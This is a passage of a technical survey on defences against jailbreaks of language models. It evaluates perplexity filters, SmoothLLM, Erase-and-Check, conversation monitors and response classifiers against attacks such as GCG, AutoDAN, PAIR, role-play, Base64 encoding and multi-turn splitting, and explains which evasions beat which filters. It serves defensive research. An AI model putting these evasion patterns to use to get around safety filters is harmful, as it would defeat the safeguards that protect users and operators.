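A jailbreak can also be unusual in only a short stretch of the prompt. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) moved a ten-token window along each prompt one token at a time and recorded the highest perplexity of any window, whereas Jain and colleagues had used fixed blocks. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts exceeded it, and scored every prompt with a single model, a variant of Llama-3-8B. They ran the attacks on 159 requests from *HarmBench* and used its judge. The table gives success rates against Vicuna-13B, alongside the rates when a filter averages perplexity over the whole prompt.

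| Attack on Vicuna-13B | No filter | Whole-prompt filter | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| Random search with a template | 85% | 85% | 3% |
| PAIR | 66% | – | 19% |
| TAP | 70% | – | 15% |
| Request with some words replaced by near-synonyms | 75% | 64% | 67% |

AutoDAN (Liu) and random search pass the whole-prompt filter because their templates are hundreds of tokens long, which dilutes the average. PAIR and TAP produce prose, but it also contains stretches to which this scoring model assigns low probability, and the windowed filter removed about three quarters of their successes here. Across the four models on which Mura and colleagues tested them, it removed 55% to 79%. Length probably contributes, since PAIR's prompts against Vicuna averaged 124 tokens, compared with 20 for the original requests, and so contain many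 more windows that could cross the threshold.

The reworded requests mostly escaped the filter because they add almost no text and keep the request recognizable, which leaves little to detect in any window. With the filter, their success rate fell from 28% to 24% against Llama-3-8B and from 11% to 9% against gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open model from 2025. The rates were already low without the filter, so it accounts for few of the failures.

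How well a perplexity filter blocks the readable templates depends almost entirely on the model that computes the perplexity. Without a filter, AutoDAN (Liu) succeeded on 29% of requests, averaged over all the models it attacked. Mura and colleagues tried 13 models as scorers, and with 11 of them the success rate was still between 22% and 29%. The other two brought it close to zero, and Mura and colleagues chose the better of these as their filter after seeing how it did on these same attacks. An independent test could well find a smaller effect.

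Both effective scorers were retrained by their developers with representation rerouting, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. One of them gave a readable AutoDAN (Liu) prompt a peak perplexity of about 1.3 million, four times the peak for a gibberish GCG prompt. An ordinary language model would be very unlikely to assign readable English such a high perplexity. The retraining may have made these models react to text that looks like a jailbreak, in which case the filter detects something other than unnatural writing. It doesn't react to harmful subject matter alone, because nearly all the plain harmful requests passed. Such a detector might still be useful to a defender, but its results don't establish that templates and persuasive prose are improbable text.

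### Perplexity that is too low

Most perplexity filters flag only prompts that are too surprising. But on Vicuna-7B, the suffixes from AutoDAN (Zhu) had a mean perplexity of 12, when the median for users' prompts was 126. That is itself unusual, and a filter could have a lower threshold as well as an upper one. (The classifier that Alon and Kamfonas trained on perplexity and length could in principle learn such a rule, since decision trees can flag any range of values.)

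Zhu and colleagues didn't test a filter that blocks text with unusually low perplexity, but their results imply how well one would have worked. They found that a filter blocking high-perplexity text would have to block more than 90% of harmless prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. So at the perplexity that only 10% of harmless prompts fall below, the attack still has successful suffixes below that point for at least 60% of requests. A filter that blocked everything below it would flag 10% of harmless prompts and reduce the success rate from 88% to at most 28%. This assumes that the filter scores the suffix alone, as theirs did, whereas a real filter would first have to find the suffix.

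The filter would flag too many harmless prompts for a defense that an attacker can easily get around. With the upper threshold, which already blocked a tenth of harmless prompts, it would flag one in five. Those affected would include people who draft their messages with a chatbot or paste in a standard contract clause or software licence.

Meanwhile, the attacker only has to write somewhat less predictable text. Raising perplexity to 126 is easier for a search than lowering it, because it leaves more tokens to choose from. The suffixes from AutoDAN (Zhu) against Llama-2 already averaged 225 or more. The prompt that Thompson and Sklar optimized jointly on several models scored between 106 and 124 on those models, close to the median user prompt, so a two-sided filter would probably have passed it. Low perplexity is therefore typical of attacks on weakly defended models, where the search has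 more freedom, and not of fluent jailbreaks in general.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested detectors on a mixture of fluent attacks and harmless prompts chosen to have about three times the attacks' perplexity, resetting each detector's threshold for this mixture. At its best threshold, the windowed filter flagged 99% of the harmless prompts. Their own detector flagged 18% and caught 84% of the attacks, which they attribute to harmless prompts having steady entropy even when their words are hard to predict. Their detector is one-sided, because very predictable text never raises an alarm and pulls the running total back towards zero. A second total that accumulated falls in entropy would cover the other side, but they did not try one.

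### Prompts that safety training did not cover

All of these measures compare a prompt with text that a language model has learned to predict. Jailbreaks that read like everyday language may still be unusual relative to the much smaller set of prompts used in safety training. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalization, in which a model can follow kinds of prompts that it hasn't learned to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this and the other explanation in *Jailbroken* a prominent hypothesis, and says that the reasons safeguards fail are insufficiently understood.

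The companion explanation, competing objectives, doesn't require an unusual prompt. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a user tells the model to open its answer with cheerful agreement, following the instruction makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. *Jailbroken* tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Telling the model to open with agreement succeeded on 22% of them, compared with 6% when the instruction specified a neutral greeting instead. Rules against the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, and the inverse rules on none. Training a model on thousands of such prompts could still leave the conflict in place, because the usual training objective also penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

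Two results in *Jailbroken* could have contradicted the predictions of mismatched generalization. In the first, Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack, including one that succeeded on 75% of the requests against GPT-4. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on Claude. The protection seems not to have extended far beyond the kind of attack that the training covered.

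The second result concerns Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. The explanation implies that an encoded request should succeed only against a model able to decode it. Base64 requests succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 and 3% of the time against GPT-3.5, which usually failed to understand them. A larger model can therefore be vulnerable to an attack that a smaller one can't understand. But GPT-4 also refused 66% of the encoded requests, although its safety training had probably included few or none, so refusal did carry over to a very unfamiliar form, though not reliably.

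All of these models date from 2023. Nobody outside the companies could inspect their training data, so *Jailbroken* claims only indirect confirmation and calls for open replications of safety training.

Later papers have tended to assert the explanation more than test it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, had GPT-4 rewrite harmful requests in obscure, ornate language. They then plotted the prompts' representations in Llama-2-7B's top layer, reduced to two dimensions. Plain harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups. Some obscure prompts lay far from both, and Huang and colleagues interpret these as outside the distribution that safety training covers.

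The plot supports less than that. Huang and colleagues did not compare the prompts with any safety training data, so distance on the plot is only a proxy for distance from that data. Obscure versions of simple harmful requests still fell mostly among the harmful ones, so obscurity alone had little effect. The prompts that moved furthest combined obscure wording with several handwritten jailbreak techniques, some of which work by creating conflicts between the model's objectives. Of these combined prompts, Huang and colleagues plotted only the ones they already knew to be effective. Almost any explanation would lead one to expect successful jailbreaks to lie away from the requests the model refuses.

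*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* proposes a better test, in which the prediction comes before the result. It combines attack techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that the combination goes beyond what safety training generalizes to. A successful combination would not settle the matter, because several techniques together also push harder against refusal, so the competing objectives explanation predicts the same outcome.

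If a prompt counts as "covered" whenever refusals carry over to it, every jailbreak is uncovered by definition, and the explanation can't be wrong. It is testable only if coverage means similarity to the training examples, by a measure researchers fix before running any attacks. They would need a model whose safety training data they know, and they would need to score both prompts that work and prompts that fail. If the explanation is right, then among prompts the model can understand, those less similar to the training examples should succeed more often. Refused prompts that are unfamiliar and successful prompts that are close to the examples would both count against it.

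Addepalli and colleagues came close to such a test with their paraphrases, but they could only suspect that developers had trained on the original requests. R2D2, the *HarmBench* model, is a more direct case because it is publicly known to have been trained against GCG. Mura and colleagues report that GCG succeeded against it on none of 159 requests, while PAIR succeeded on 57% and TAP on 79%. These results fit the coverage explanation well. But AutoDAN (Liu) succeeded on only 9% and random search with its usual template on 1%, although R2D2 wasn't trained against either. Andriushchenko and colleagues raised random search's success rate to 90% just by changing the template. Mura and colleagues don't report results for the same attacks on the model before this training, so it may already have had some of this resistance. If the resistance does come from the training, refusals spread to some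 unfamiliar prompts and not to others, and the coverage explanation doesn't yet predict which.

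## What can defences that look for unusual inputs still do?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on prompts produced by a search. Defenses must also handle handwritten jailbreaks, which attackers can copy from public forums. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 preprint, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defenses against such prompts on recent open models.

### Public jailbreaks against six defenses

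Pratap and colleagues gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit communities, code repositories and academic papers, and added some of their own. The prompts are fluent and use techniques such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The researchers tested them on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without each defence. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled which answers complied, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

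Without a defense, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts, so a defense could show a benefit only on the other two models. The table gives the attack success rates on those two for the five defenses that examine single prompts.

| Defense | What it relies on | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | Jailbreaks are improbable text | 11% | 52% |
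| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks a jailbreak | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | A jailbreak is a plain request with a short addition | 20% | 43% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks a jailbreak | 32% | 62.5% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and restoring them breaks a jailbreak | 36% | 28% |

Pratap and colleagues report that the perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records cover the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so about 69 of the 600 records at each threshold were successful jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas had warned in 2023 that their filter would miss jailbreaks written by people, and this test confirms it on 2026 models. Pratap and colleagues add that no other threshold would help, because the jailbreaks are at least as probable as harmless prompts. They did not measure how many harmless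 prompts any of the single-prompt defenses would block.

A filter that never fires can't change an answer, so the first two rows of the table should match except for chance. On Phi-4 they differ by 13 points. A second heuristic filtered 803 of the records, but Pratap and colleagues don't explain whether this affected the answers. Random variation of this size would make most of the other differences hard to interpret, including the rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM on Phi-4. They suspect that random typing errors weakened the model's refusals, and they give a p-value of about 0.03. But they tested 30 pairs of model and defense without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one p-value that low would be expected by chance. They also call this rise the largest effect in the single-prompt tests, although self-denoised smoothing lowered Granite's rate by 28 points.

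The sixth defense monitors whole conversations. For this test, the attacker split each request over four turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 42% ended in a jailbreak. The rate was 76% for DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single prompt. The monitor scores each turn for harm and keeps a running total, much as Alshaalan and Rodrigues do with entropy at each token. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful jailbreaks and in 15% of the other conversations. Each turn looked harmless by itself, so the total rose little.

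This result is weaker evidence against the published monitor than it seems. The monitor's designers reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. They didn't specify how to accumulate the scores, so Pratap and colleagues used their own rule. Half of the runs used a simple keyword scorer, and the paper doesn't report those results separately. The conversations without a jailbreak also seem to have been failed attacks, so an alarm during one isn't clearly a mistake.

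None of the attacks were adapted to the defenses. This strengthens the finding about the perplexity filter, because attackers didn't need to know it was there to get past it.

### Guarantees that assume a short suffix

Two of the audited defenses have mathematical guarantees. Both guarantees depend on a property that separates optimized suffixes from ordinary requests, though neither is stated in terms of perplexity.

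SmoothLLM relies on the fragility of optimized suffixes. Robey and colleagues (2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix usually destroys its effect, whereas a person's question survives a few typing errors. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, has the model answer them all, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

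The guarantee assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, which means that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. From k, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, and the share of characters changed, Robey and colleagues calculate α, the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies fail:

chance of success = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

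C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. In the Llama-2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 16 characters at random alters about nine in the suffix, so if k is 5, the jailbreak fails on nearly every copy. With ten copies, the defence has a 99.4% chance of success if α is 0.8, 15% if α is 0.3, and zero if α is zero. Voting therefore amplifies the usual result for a single copy, so it can't help against a fluent jailbreak that still makes sense after a few typing errors.

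Measured results for SmoothLLM follow this pattern. It cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to the defence by optimizing it against an approximation of SmoothLLM that allows gradients, but this version did no better. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. ReG-QA's plain questions kept most of their success on GPT-3.5 in the comparison by Addepalli and colleagues.

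SmoothLLM makes the model answer N altered copies of each message, though even two copies cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 98% to 14%. It also makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes paraphrasing or summarizing the copies instead. This semantic smoothing failed in the audit, understandably, because rewording a text without changing its meaning doesn't remove a harmful request contained in that meaning.

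Robey and colleagues found that they could fix the loss of quality by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. On a test of following instructions, this variant matched the undefended model. SmoothLLM then works as a detector for prompts that are unusual because their effect depends on their exact spelling.

Erase-and-Check instead relies on the attacker having added text to a request that is recognizably harmful without it. The defense, introduced by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, so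 the defense flags the prompt whenever the filter recognizes that request as harmful.

The guarantee therefore holds for every suffix up to the limit, including fluent ones from AutoDAN (Zhu) or BEAST. It also requires no testing against attacks, only a measurement of how often the filter recognizes plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for a filter that prompts Llama 2 and 100% for a small classifier. They trained the classifier on requests from the collection they tested it on, so 100% may be too high for requests worded differently.

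A harmless prompt has to pass 21 checks instead of one, and shortening can make it look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" can be shortened to "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues trained the classifier on shortened harmless prompts so that it would be less likely to flag them. With d set to 20, the defense let through 97% of harmless prompts when it used Llama 2 and 98% when it used the classifier.

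The number of checks grows quickly if the addition can be anywhere. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20, trying every deletion of a single block takes about 2,000 checks, and trying every combination of up to 20 deleted tokens takes more than 10^20. A handwritten template that puts 100 tokens before the request and 100 after it would need about 500 million checks. More importantly, prompts from PAIR or ReG-QA may not contain the plain request at all, in which case no deletion recovers it.

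The audit tested this by erasing 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt. The success rate, averaged over six models, was 13.16% at all three levels, as one would expect if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text. Other parts of this result are hard to interpret. Pratap and colleagues count 91 missed jailbreaks among prompts for which every shortened version was "unsafe". If "unsafe" was the filter's label, the published defense would have blocked all 91.

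### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it?

Tramèr's theorem turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a slow classifier that is robust at ε/2. Tramèr also proves the converse, so the two tasks are equivalent apart from the halved distance and the computation required. He compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Published guarantees for images come close to this factor of two. The best certified classifier he cites handles 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector achieves 37% at 8/255.

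The proof applies to text as well as images, because it works for any measure of distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One such measure for text is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one prompt into another. If a detector rejected or correctly classified every prompt within 20 edits of an ordinary one, a slow search could use that detector to correctly classify every prompt within 10 edits, without rejecting any.

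But edit distance is a poor way to describe jailbreaks. An attacker can reword a whole request so that it is many edits from the original but still asks for the same thing. Conversely, 20 edits are enough to turn most one-sentence harmful requests into harmless ones, so no detector could be robust at that distance. Tramèr found this mistake in a published claim that a detector for handwritten digits was robust at a distance larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At a distance small enough to make sense, the theorem covers only small changes to a known request, which excludes most of what PAIR and ReG-QA do.

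The theorem also requires more robustness than a chatbot needs if the defender accepts some unnecessary refusals. Tramèr's classifier must correctly label altered inputs, whether harmless or harmful. Kumar and colleagues point out that a chatbot's user has no reason to disguise a harmless question as a harmful one, so their guarantee covers only harmful prompts. The chatbot also gives the same refusal whether a defence rejects a prompt or labels it harmful.

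Tramèr's result concerns the worst case within a given distance, so it doesn't prove that jailbreaks are undetectable. It doesn't even prove that a perplexity filter can't stop GCG, since unmodified GCG isn't designed to evade filters. His survey is more relevant to jailbreak research. Most of the detectors whose claims looked implausible had been tested only on fixed attacks, but their designers had concluded that they would stop all attacks. Results for prompt detectors that no one has tried to evade, including Alshaalan and Rodrigues's, should be treated with the same caution.

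### Where a perplexity filter is still useful

Copying a published GCG suffix takes no skill, and a perplexity filter stops nearly all such copies. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for chatbot developers, recommends perplexity rules as a quicker and cheaper alternative to asking a language model to check every message. The rules use GPT-2 and, according to the documentation, take an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU for prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens.

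NVIDIA offers two rules. The one described earlier scores the beginning and end of a prompt, and catches 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts with a false positive rate of 0.04%. The other divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which favours long, predictable prompts, although NVIDIA writes on the same page that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. This rule suits long handwritten templates but gives gibberish a score close to zero. It catches 31% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of the other prompts.

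If one message in 10,000 in a live service is an attack of the type a rule targets, the GCG rule, with its false positive rate of 0.04%, would produce about four false alarms for each attack it catches, and the length rule would produce about 2,400. A developer could reasonably block a message on the GCG rule alone, but could use the length rule at most to prompt a further check.

Jain and colleagues also preferred further checks to blocking. They proposed paraphrasing only the flagged prompts, so that a false alarm results in a slightly reworded question instead of a refusal. They suggested using repeated flags to identify malicious users. Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed using a filter to choose which prompts go to a classifier that needs more computation.

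However, a classifier that sees only flagged prompts can't catch what the filter passes. With the audit's perplexity filter as the first stage, the classifier would never have run, and all 346 jailbreaks would have gone through. Saving computation this way is safe only if the filter rarely misses the attacks the classifier is meant to catch, which is true of perplexity filters for gibberish but not for public jailbreaks. A developer could instead block obvious gibberish first and send everything else to the classifier, but this saves little computation because gibberish is rare.

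Boreiko and colleagues measured how much extra computation an attacker needs when facing a neural filter. That extra computation may discourage someone who needs thousands of new jailbreaks, but it does little to stop someone who copies one from a forum.

### Who pays for false alarms

False alarms mostly affect people whose text differs from the English prose that developers use to set thresholds. NVIDIA intends both of its rules for English only, and Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair filter rejected most requests in Finnish. Code, error logs and lists of product numbers can also trigger false alarms, because such text is often hard to predict.

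A rule against predictable text can also flag legitimate prompts. NVIDIA's developers read the length rule's false positives and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. They consider the rule generally safe for simple question answering, where users have little reason to send such text. It would work poorly for a service that receives messages from other software, which often sends long standard instructions.

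Sending flagged prompts to a second check spares wrongly flagged users a refusal but still delays them. Paraphrasing could damage code, where exact wording matters. A separate threshold for each language or type of text would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could then write in whichever language has the most lenient threshold.

The filter also has to be running. NVIDIA's jailbreak detection lets every message through when the detector crashes or takes too long, and the user gets no error. The documentation advises developers to monitor the detector and to combine it with checks that don't depend on an outside service.

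### Judging the answer instead

A defender can ignore how a prompt is written and check whether the answer is harmful. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, compared this approach with checking the prompt's wording, using 520 harmful requests and 13 open models. They tested three kinds of suffix: random characters, GCG strings and fluent phrases that their search assembled from the model's likely continuations. Each suffix ended with the opening words of a compliant answer. A language model counted an attack as successful if any of eight suffixes drew an answer that complied and stayed on topic, and its judgments agreed well with 300 human labels.

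The perplexity filter scored the whole prompt, with a threshold of 1,000. The response classifier was Llama Guard 3.

| Suffixes | No defense | Perplexity filter | Response classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% | at most 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% | at most 1.0% |
| Fluent phrases | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% | 16.6–17.5% |

The perplexity filter stopped GCG but let through almost all the random characters, whose average perplexity of 871 is below the threshold. A filter can therefore miss gibberish too, if its threshold is set only for the strings that GCG produces. The response classifier lowered all three success rates by about 50 to 60 points. It blocked 52% to 56% of answers for every kind of suffix, and Li and Liu conclude that its decisions depend on the content of the answer, not the style of the prompt.

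The fluent suffixes still did better behind the classifier, keeping about 23% of their successes, compared with 13% for GCG and 11% for random characters. One likely reason is that the eight fluent suffixes differ more from one another, so they give an attacker more separate chances. The classifier helped much less on Qwen2.5-72B, where the fluent suffixes succeeded on 37.9% of requests without a defense and 30.4% behind the classifier. Some of these answers may be harmless ones that the judge wrongly counted as successes, since the judge and Llama Guard are different models and can disagree. If not, the classifier did little to protect one of the models that were hardest to jailbreak.

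The choice of judge can also make a response classifier look better than it is. The audit used Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers were jailbreaks. A service that screened answers with the same classifier and instructions would have blocked every jailbreak the audit counted, because an answer counted only if the classifier flagged it. Li and Liu avoid this problem by using a separate judge. They did not try to produce answers that Llama Guard wouldn't flag, however, so their figures don't show how well it would work against an attacker who did.

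Anthropic's first system of such classifiers, from 2025, used one on prompts and another on answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so 0.38% isn't a false positive rate, but it is far below the false positive rates of Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters. In new adversarial tests, attackers got past the older system with exchanges whose harm was clear only when they were read as a whole. The newer classifiers therefore judge each answer together with its prompt, and they were substantially more robust when people tried to break them.

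The same study adds linear probes, which are small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activations. The chat model computes these activations anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation. Probes are trained to recognize harmful content, so they can react to prompts that look ordinary. Combining the probes with separate classifiers improved performance.
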